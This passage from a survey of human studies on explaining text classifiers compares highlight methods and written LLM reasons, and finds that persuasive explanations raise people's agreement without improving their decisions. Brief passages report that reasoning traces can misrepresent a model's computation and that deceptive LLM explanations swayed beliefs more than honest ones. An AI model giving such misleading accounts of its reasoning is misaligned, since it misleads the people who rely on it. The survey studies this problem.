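| Random words | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies of the text | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient method | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The network's errors are the most informative cases, because people who ignore the highlights and guess the true label will fail to predict the network's label. On film reviews that the network mislabelled, workers guessed its wrong label 81% of the time from ten words chosen by deletion and 47% of the time from ten random words.

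With random highlights, workers guessed correctly on only 57% of the reviews that the network had labelled correctly. They would probably have done much better by reading each review and judging its sentiment, so many seem to have relied on the highlighted words instead.

Highlights helped less with the newsgroup posts. The network confidently assigned one email from the atheism group to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "seminary" and "question", which were more common in the Christianity group, but workers guessed "atheism". A film review network had learned from its training data that "quentin" and "clint" were signs of a positive review, and most workers who saw these words highlighted guessed wrong. Nguyen suggests also showing the words that count against the prediction, or how often each word occurs in each class.

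Developers often test highlights without people by deleting the highest-scoring words until the label changes. For film reviews, changing the label required deleting about 6% of the words in the order given by the deletion method and 68% in random order. But scores on this test correlated only moderately with how well workers guessed the classifier's output, and for correct predictions of one newsgroup the correlation was in the wrong direction.

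### How a highlight gives the label away

People can guess "positive" from highlights on "funniest" and "hilarious" without learning anything that would help them with the next review. If an explanation method coloured the first word of a text when the label was positive and the last word when it was negative, people could predict every output after a few examples. They would still know nothing about how the classifier works, and without the colours they could only guess.

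Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME can reveal the answer even more directly, because its display may include the predicted probability. They therefore withheld explanations when they tested people:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new examples.
3. They studied the original 16 again, now with explanations.
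4. They predicted the output for the same new examples again, without explanations.

The researchers also balanced the examples so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always guessed the true label would score 50%.

In a second kind of test, participants saw an example with its true label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one. The explanation could stay on the screen because it did not reveal the output for the edited version.

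The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the text task, they predicted a neural network's labels for sentences from film reviews. Before they saw explanations, their predictions were correct about 63% of the time. The table combines results from both kinds of test.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
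| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Words that nearly guarantee the prediction (Anchor) | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| A similar training sentence | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 |
| Step-by-step edits that change the label | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 |

None of these changes was significant, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful gain. When the same kind of test used census profiles instead of text, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.014). One likely reason is that every profile has the same few features, so a weight people learn from one profile applies to the next, whereas two reviews may share hardly any words.

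One of the edited sentences shows how an explanation can be correct but unhelpful. The original called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the network labelled it positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network labelled it negative. Anchor had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive label, which gave people no information about a sentence without that word. LIME had given every word a weight below 0.04, so none of the edits looked important. Only 7 of 13 responses were right.

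Participants gave LIME the highest average rating of any explanation for text, 4.8 out of 7, although their accuracy hardly changed. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they rated an explanation highly. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned once the examples were gone.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used a similar two-phase test on the explanations a language model writes for its own answers. Both people and language models made the predictions.

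### Language models in place of participants

Researchers now often have a language model predict the classifier's output, which is faster than recruiting people. Sun trains the model on texts with their most important words marked and measures how much the marks improve its predictions. Sun leaves out explanations written in sentences because they could reveal the label.

A language model can also score well by ignoring the explanations and solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a language model that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding examples or explanations often did not change its guesses, and explicitly telling it to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

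Some agreement is inevitable when both models are accurate. Suppose a classifier and a language model are each right on 90% of texts in a two-class task, and their errors are independent. They will agree on:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Hase and Bansal's balanced examples prevent people from succeeding by guessing the true label. Another remedy is to replace the class names with meaningless ones, so that the language model can't infer the true label and has to use the explanations.

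*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model to predict how other models would answer modified questions. Among explanations based on importance scores, naming the most important sentence helped more than naming individual words. Rewriting the evidence as fluent prose added very little.

### Editing reviews to lower the classifier's confidence

People who understand part of how a classifier works may still be unable to predict its output, because the output depends on every word in the text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore gave people a task they could do knowing only a few influential words. The study used real and invented hotel reviews like Lai and Tan's, because people have few expectations about how the real and invented ones differ.

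Participants first guessed whether a classifier had labelled a review genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence in its label by editing the review. The label and confidence updated as they typed. Edits could not change the guest's experience, so participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly.

Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. After guessing the label of a training review, people in most groups saw highlights, which updated as they edited. The test reviews never had highlights. The researchers put one test review after every two training reviews to make the lessons easier to remember.

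The 173 participants were divided between a linear classifier, which was right on 88% of reviews, and BERT, which was right on 90%. For the linear classifier, the highlights showed its actual word weights. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from an empty input to the real text.

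Two more groups saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The researchers trained it on 13,700 more hotel reviews that BERT had labeled, and it reproduced BERT's labels for 88% of the reviews. Unlike LIME's weights, this model's weights are the same for every review. One of the two groups also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class.

| Classifier and training help | Correct guesses | Confidence lowered, training (points) | Confidence lowered, test (points) | Labels changed, test |
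|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, weights and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's because participants could test their ideas on the classifier. They made about 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the classifier's output for roughly 225 different texts. Even the exact weights of a linear model did not help them predict its labels.

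Editing produced clearer differences. For the linear classifier, the word weights helped a lot while people could see them, but the advantage shrank to about 3 points on the test reviews. Arora and colleagues call this gain significant at the 5% level, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0 points.

For BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped on the test reviews. People who had seen both the imitation's weights and the word list lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than people without explanations (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9), and the share of reviews on which they changed its label was 18.7 percentage points higher. Most of the benefit came with the word list, since people who had seen only the weights lowered BERT's confidence by just 5.0 points more than people without explanations, and the evidence for that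 difference was weak (p < 0.1).

The list may have helped because it named words that people could add to the review, whereas highlights can only suggest which words to remove. At test time, when the list was no longer visible, 18% of people's insertions still contained a word from it. Yet this group guessed BERT's labels no better than the other groups. Knowing that a word pushes the output towards "genuine" is enough to improve an edit, but predicting the label also requires weighing that word against the other words in the review.

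People did pay attention to the highlights. Arora and colleagues report that, for about 45–55% of examples, the first word people deleted or replaced was among the 20% most strongly highlighted, compared with about 20% for random edits. The figures for individual methods range from 43% to 67%. The highest was for replacements by people who saw LIME highlights, but their edits to highlighted words lowered BERT's confidence less than similar edits by people who saw integrated gradients or the imitation's weights, because LIME highlighted words that mattered less.

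### Choosing the better classifier

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) compared nine ways of selecting words or phrases, two of them random. They used neural networks that classified Amazon reviews by sentiment and scientific abstracts by field (computer science, mathematics or physics). Crowdworkers judged the reviews, and graduates and postgraduate students judged the abstracts.

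People did three tasks:

- **Choose a model.** Two models had given a text the same label, and people decided which model's highlights were more reasonable. One model was less accurate because it had too little training or had learned from a narrow range of topics.
- **Name the class.** People saw only three words or phrases from a text that the model had classified with high confidence, and guessed its class.
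- **Resolve an uncertain case.** People saw the predicted class, the model's probabilities, and evidence for and against the prediction, but not the text. They then guessed the true class.

Confident answers scored 1 if right and -1 if wrong, and unsure answers scored 0.5 if right and -0.5 if wrong. Each cell gives the average score for reviews, then for abstracts.

| Task | Random words | LIME | Highest score of any method |
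|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | 0.02 / −0.11 | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.12 |
| Name the class | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| Resolve an uncertain case | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.10 / 0.17 |

The words LIME selected conveyed the predicted class best but were almost useless for choosing the better model. They also conveyed wrong labels well, scoring 0.64 on misclassified texts and about 0.75 on correctly classified ones. An explanation's words can therefore make people confident of the model's label even when it is wrong.

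People choosing between models tended to prefer whichever explanation highlighted more text. This put a decision-tree method at a disadvantage because it usually highlighted fewer phrases for the better model. Some people also penalized highlights that crossed a sentence boundary.

In uncertain cases, every method had a negative average score when the model was wrong, but an implausible explanation could help. For example, the model gave one computer science abstract a 48% probability of being physics and a 7% probability of being computer science. The evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning, and a participant confidently chose computer science.

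Ribeiro and colleagues had more success when they asked people to choose between two classifiers trained on the Christianity and atheism newsgroups. One was the classifier described earlier, which relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". The researchers trained the other after removing many such words from the data by hand. To see which would work better outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

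| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion compared two classifiers' explanations for six documents. Each explanation showed up to six words. Although the worse classifier had the higher score on the usual test, the crowdworkers were good at identifying the better one with every version of the explanations. They did best when they saw LIME explanations for documents selected to cover many different words.

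The selection works as follows. If W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation for document i, the overall importance of the word is:

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|)

The algorithm repeatedly adds the document whose explanation has the greatest total importance from words not yet covered. Suppose two explanations both contain "Posting" and "Host", and a third contains "church". After picking one of the first two, the algorithm will pick the third, because the other one of the pair adds nothing new. It always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

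These crowdworkers may have succeeded where Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants struggled because they compared six documents rather than one and because the bad classifier's words were obviously irrelevant to religion. An undertrained model can be worse without relying on any strange words. The experiment also favoured people's intuition, since the researchers made the better classifier by removing words they considered unsuitable. Judging a classifier by whether its words seem suitable could lead people to reject one that uses "problems" as a sign of a positive review.

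Explanations that reveal an obvious flaw can also lower people's trust in a classifier. For an experiment with photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing ten predictions, 10 of 27 people trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing explanations, 3 of them trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

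### Correcting the words a classifier uses

If people can recognise unsuitable words, they may be able to repair a classifier as well as reject it. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark words that the original newsgroup classifier should not use, then retrained it without those words. Ten people each produced a new classifier. Five more people then worked on each of those, and another five on each of the resulting 50, giving 250 classifiers in the last round.

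Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages and had no machine learning experience. They spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round. When the documents were selected for coverage, workers removed about 200 words by the end. Of those words, 174 were each chosen by at least half the workers, so they largely agreed on what was irrelevant.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, let people change word weights as well as remove words. Their program looked like an email application and sorted messages about hockey and baseball. It used naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies together how likely each word is in each class. The probability of a word in a class is:

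P(word | class) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in that class's training messages, and the sums cover all the words the classifier uses. p is normally 1, which keeps an unseen word from having a probability of zero. In this program, people could raise p by dragging a bar next to the word.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in each class. "Ice" occurs twice in hockey messages and once in baseball messages. Its probability is 3/50 = 6% for hockey and 2/50 = 4% for baseball, so each "ice" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 1.5. If someone raises p for "ice" in hockey from 1 to 12, its hockey probability becomes 14/61 = 23%, and each "ice" multiplies the odds by 5.7.

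The classifier started with only five training messages per sport, and 77 people had 30 minutes to improve it. One group could see explanations, change words and label messages, while the other could only label messages.

| | Explanations and word changes | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score of the resulting classifier | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score using all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
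| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with explanations also each added about 35 words, removed 8 and changed weights 18 times. They got a better classifier from far fewer labels. But the program used only a small set of words, initially ten. When Kulesza and colleagues instead used every word in the labelled messages, the labels from the group that only labelled messages produced the better classifier. That comparison left out people's word changes, so it mainly shows the benefit of having four times as many labels.

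The test of understanding asked why a classifier would give certain labels to short messages about swimming and tennis. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious connection to either sport. However, the people who had used explanations also had a display of the classifier's important words during the test, so they could look up some of the answers. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by hiding explanations. Even with this help, people rarely understood that the number of messages in each folder also affected the prediction.

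### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

Someone who can predict a classifier's output may still accept its mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations that work equally well for prediction also work equally well for decisions. The study used photographs of meals instead of text. A simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage, and was right 75% of the time.

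The AI's explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer and explanation, then judged the fat content themselves.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
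| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trusted more by people predicting the AI | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted more by people making decisions | 35% | 65% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but people making decisions caught significantly more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals (p = 0.01). They still trusted the ingredient lists more. A developer who relied on either the prediction test or the decision-makers' preferences would have missed the advantage of similar meals. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

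Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can make a decision without looking at it closely. Ingredient lists took more effort to evaluate, so people making decisions may have simply accepted the AI's answer.

Thinking aloud may also change how much attention people pay, as it may have in Chen, Liao and colleagues' sessions with biographies. When 11 other people thought aloud while making the same decisions, eight preferred similar meals as explanations, as did most people in the prediction experiment.

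## Checking predictions explained in sentences

A language model can explain a label in a sentence, such as "She teaches at a high school, so she is a teacher." A sentence can do things that highlights can't. It can point out that a word is missing, take account of "never" in front of "worked at a university", or explain why "problems" suggests a happy customer. But a highlighted word is at least certain to be in the text, and its colour usually comes from a calculation on the model. A written reason offers neither assurance, so the reader has three things to check:

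1. Are the stated facts in the text?
2. Do they support the label over its rivals?
3. Did they have any part in the prediction?

Take an invented model that sorts biographies into teachers and professors. It receives this text:

> Ellen Marsh teaches chemistry in Leeds. She runs a science club for children and has written two textbooks.

The model predicts "teacher", and its explanation is that Marsh runs a science club for children. The club is in the text, and it favours "teacher" over "professor", since schoolteachers are more likely to run one. To find out whether the club affected the prediction, someone has to change the text and run the model again.

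| Version of the text | Probability of teacher |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Without the science club | 80% |
| "Alan" and "he" instead of "Ellen" and "she" | 38% |

Removing the club from the biography makes almost no difference, but changing Marsh's gender while keeping the club reverses the label. The stated reason is true and sensible, but the model relied mostly on gender. A reader who saw only the biography, the label and the reason could not have discovered this.

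Marsh may well be a teacher, and someone who only needs to know whether this label is right can treat the club as evidence, regardless of whether or how the model used it. The third question matters more to someone deciding whether the model is fit for use, because the same model might label a woman professor "teacher" if she ran a similar club, and give the same reason.

Some models also write a long reasoning trace before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that people use these traces, summaries of them or explanations written afterwards to decide whether to trust an answer. However, there is evidence that the traces do not faithfully represent the model's computation.

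### Explanations built from readers' own cues

Highlights tend to look arbitrary on fake reviews because real and fake reviews use much the same words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tried replacing highlights with sentences about the cues people already use, in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They first interviewed ten university graduates, who thought aloud while judging real and fake product reviews.

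Participants tended to believe short reviews in plain words and to doubt long, detailed ones. They trusted reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses, and distrusted contradictions, digressions and repeated urging to buy. Casual photos seemed more genuine than polished ones. Emotion could make a review more or less believable. One participant took repeated words as a sign of real excitement but found too much optimism suspicious.

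The researchers built these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0. The model had to classify a review as real or fake, name two or three cues, and explain how a person would perceive each one and why it influenced the classification. If cues conflicted, the model also had to explain why one outweighed the other. The researchers then used a second prompt to have the model turn this output into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper. This prompt did not include the review, so the model could not correct any false statements it had made about the review in the first stage.

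One of the fake reviews praised a children's product that the writer had bought for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. ChatGPT called this an unbelievable contradiction. It also cited the review's generic praise, awkward punctuation and unexplained enthusiasm for the brand. A reader can easily confirm that the review mentions both gifts. But a parent of two children could have bought the product twice, so the two gifts are weak evidence that the review is fake, even though the label is correct.

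166 online shoppers looked at six reviews, each with a written explanation and a version with highlighted words, and spent at least two minutes on each. They compared the two explanations on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (sentences much better). The last column shows the average rating divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect.

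| Scale | Average | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Participants preferred the sentences to the highlights on every scale (p < 0.001). They found the sentences clear and logical, but many could not see why particular words were highlighted. A few valued the highlights for their speed, and several suggested combining the two, for instance by adding a short note on why each highlighted word mattered.

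The scales mostly measured the same thing. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, and trust and decision support correlated nearly as strongly with both. Only mental effort was clearly separate. The table is therefore better evidence of a strong general preference than of five separate advantages.

ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so these ratings do not measure whether participants could catch an error. On the trust scale, participants judged which explanation made them believe more strongly that the AI was right. Strengthening that belief is good when the label is right but dangerous when it is wrong. Even "decision support" measured only whether people felt the explanation helped them decide better.

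The comparison also involved two classifiers. The highlights came from applying relevance propagation to an older fake-review model, while ChatGPT produced both the labels and the written reasons. In the published example, the highlighted review had also lost its capitals and punctuation, which made it harder to read.

Building explanations from people's own cues is also risky because those cues may be wrong. Unaided participants in Lai and Tan's study could hardly tell real hotel reviews from invented ones. One of Naveed and colleagues' interviewees had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but found that this was not always so. An explanation based on that belief would be easy to understand but would repeat the reader's mistake. Naveed and colleagues did not try to reproduce the classifier's actual reasoning or measure whether the explanations matched it.

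### News items checked by crowdworkers and journalists

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, did include wrong predictions. They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with a simulated AI's rating. The AI wrongly rated one true item as fake and one fake item as true. The researchers chose clear-cut items for these errors to make them easier to notice.

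One group saw only the AI's rating. A second group also saw how hard the article was to read, with highlights on emotional language and claims worth checking. The third saw the rating and a written explanation. All the explanations came from people rather than a model. The researchers marked the highlights by hand and based the written explanations on the work of professional fact-checkers.

| | Alone | With the AI |
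|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| AI | 75% | |

Crowdworkers using the AI were significantly more accurate than either crowdworkers or the AI alone. Journalists were already much better than the AI and gained almost nothing from it. These results combine all three groups, including people who saw no explanation, so the crowdworkers' gain is not due to explanations alone.

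Schmitt and colleagues report that crowdworkers improved most with written explanations and came close to journalists' accuracy. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both saw highlights (p = 0.02), but not when both saw written explanations (p = 0.32). Only ten journalists saw the written explanations, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups were equally accurate.

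Both kinds of explanation raised crowdworkers' trust in the AI, and neither raised it significantly more than the other. Crowdworkers and journalists agreed with the AI less when its rating was wrong, but crowdworkers followed the wrong ratings much more often than journalists did. The journalists' advantage fits the biography experiments, where people were better at rejecting a wrong label if they could have named the right one themselves.

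Written explanations in fact-checking can include facts from outside the article. This may be why they helped non-experts, since such facts are evidence about the right answer, as the true labels on similar biographies are. But the first of the three questions then becomes whether the stated fact is true, and a reader has to check that in a source other than the article.

### Screening proposals with and without reasons

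Initial screening of a proposal is also a two-class judgement about a text, since the proposal either passes or fails. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment covering 3,002 such decisions. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendations, or with those recommendations and written reasons for them.

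Evaluators with AI assistance were 19% more likely than those without it to make the decision GPT-4 recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons to the recommendations increased compliance further but did not improve the quality of decisions. The reasons increased compliance more when they were persuasive and consistent across the screening criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators took coherent reasons as a sign that the recommendation was right.

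*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on criteria that call for personal judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a reason. Reasons made no significant difference when the criteria concerned measurable facts. Evaluators can check a factual claim against the proposal, but not a claim that an idea isn't original enough.

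Experts and non-experts responded to the reasons in similar ways, unlike in the disinformation study. But the two studies defined expertise differently. Lane and colleagues counted 72 evaluators as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. These evaluators may not have been as good as the journalists at making the right decision unaided.

When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual criteria, evaluators who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, particularly if it gave reasons. Closer reading may have exposed weak recommendations, or evaluators who already disagreed may have looked for reasons to justify their decision.

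The accounts of the experiment differ on how much the AI helped. According to the 2025 conference paper, evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. In that version, reasons also led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through. In both versions, adding reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions.

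### More agreement without better decisions

At first this result seems odd. If a model is usually right, people who follow it more often should be right more often too. Let a be the share of its predictions that are right, and suppose that reasons raise agreement by r points when it is right and w points when it is wrong. With two classes, accuracy changes by:

a · r − (1 − a) · w

People can agree with a model more often without becoming more accurate if enough of the added agreement is with wrong predictions. If the model is right 70% of the time and agreement rises by 10 points for both correct and wrong predictions, people's accuracy increases by 7 − 3 = 4 points. But if agreement rises by 5 points for correct predictions and 12 points for wrong ones, accuracy changes by 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1 points.

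Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found signs of this pattern in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They showed 320 people tables of facts about a person, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether that person earned above a certain income or would pass a class. For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw a reason, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, and participants learned the right answer after each decision.

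People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral reasons than without any (p = 0.03), but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). Agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. Marusich and colleagues compared wrong and right predictions only after seeing the overall results, so this finding needs confirmation. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect an accuracy gain of a few points.

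More persuasive reasons did not increase agreement further. People followed extremely persuasive reasons less often than neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. They also took much longer to decide. About 30% of people outperformed GPT-4o when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral reason, compared with about 23% with either persuasive style, but this difference was not significant.

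Explanations can also distract readers from the material they need to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were deciding about. The researchers suggest that people used the explanation instead of checking the plan independently. However, the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were, so looking less at the evidence does not always lead to more agreement.

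### Helpful explanations of wrong answers

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared written reasons with highlights as explanations for a model's answers to questions about short passages. Forty people first produced 156 explanations, some by highlighting words and others by writing sentences. Most of the written ones copied or paraphrased the passage. Another 136 people then judged the model's answers, half of which were wrong. They saw explanations from the first group, from ChatGPT or from two methods of computing highlights, or no explanation at all.

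People who trusted the model more and were more satisfied with the explanations generally made worse judgements, as did people who found the explanations more helpful. Highlights from integrated gradients scored lowest on helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but people who saw them performed best on average. People who saw no explanation also did better on average than those who saw ChatGPT's explanations or highlights made by people. However, none of the differences in performance between groups was significant.

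Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which good explanations help people accept right answers but also lead them to accept wrong ones. The highlighted chains of thought described earlier had a similar effect.

The link between trust and poor performance depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that distrust helped participants in their study because the model was wrong half the time. If most of the model's answers were right, people who like the explanations might be more accurate overall, but they could still miss more of the errors.

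Deliberately misleading explanations may be particularly persuasive. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. A convincing explanation is only weak evidence that an answer is true if a model can also write one for a false answer.

### Reasons on both sides

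Like highlights, a written reason for one class can be true and relevant but leave out the evidence for another. For Dana Reed, a model could instead write a case for each class:

- **Professor:** She published research at a university.
- **Teacher:** She teaches biology at a high school.

The second reason includes the fact missing from the first. It also names the rival class, as a contrastive explanation does.

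Naveed and colleagues partly did this by prompting ChatGPT to weigh conflicting cues. Its explanation of the review about the two gifts included the writer's mention of giving the product to children, but dismissed it as outweighed by the other evidence. The researchers did not test whether acknowledging opposing evidence in this way changed people's judgements. Schmitt, Lane, Marusich and their colleagues compared explanations of the system's answer with no explanation. They did not compare them with separate cases for both answers.

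The closest test is an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. When people saw explanations for both likely answers, they agreed with uncertain predictions less often but were not significantly more accurate. Showing both explanations may reduce overreliance without helping people decide which answer is right.

That is especially likely when readers know little about the task. A language model can write a fluent case for either label on a hotel review, praising the review's concrete details in one and questioning its enthusiasm in the other. Someone who finds both cases equally convincing and picks one at random will be right half the time. Someone who accepted every label from Lai and Tan's classifier would have been right 87% of the time. Hiding the model's prediction to make people weigh both cases could therefore make their decisions much worse.
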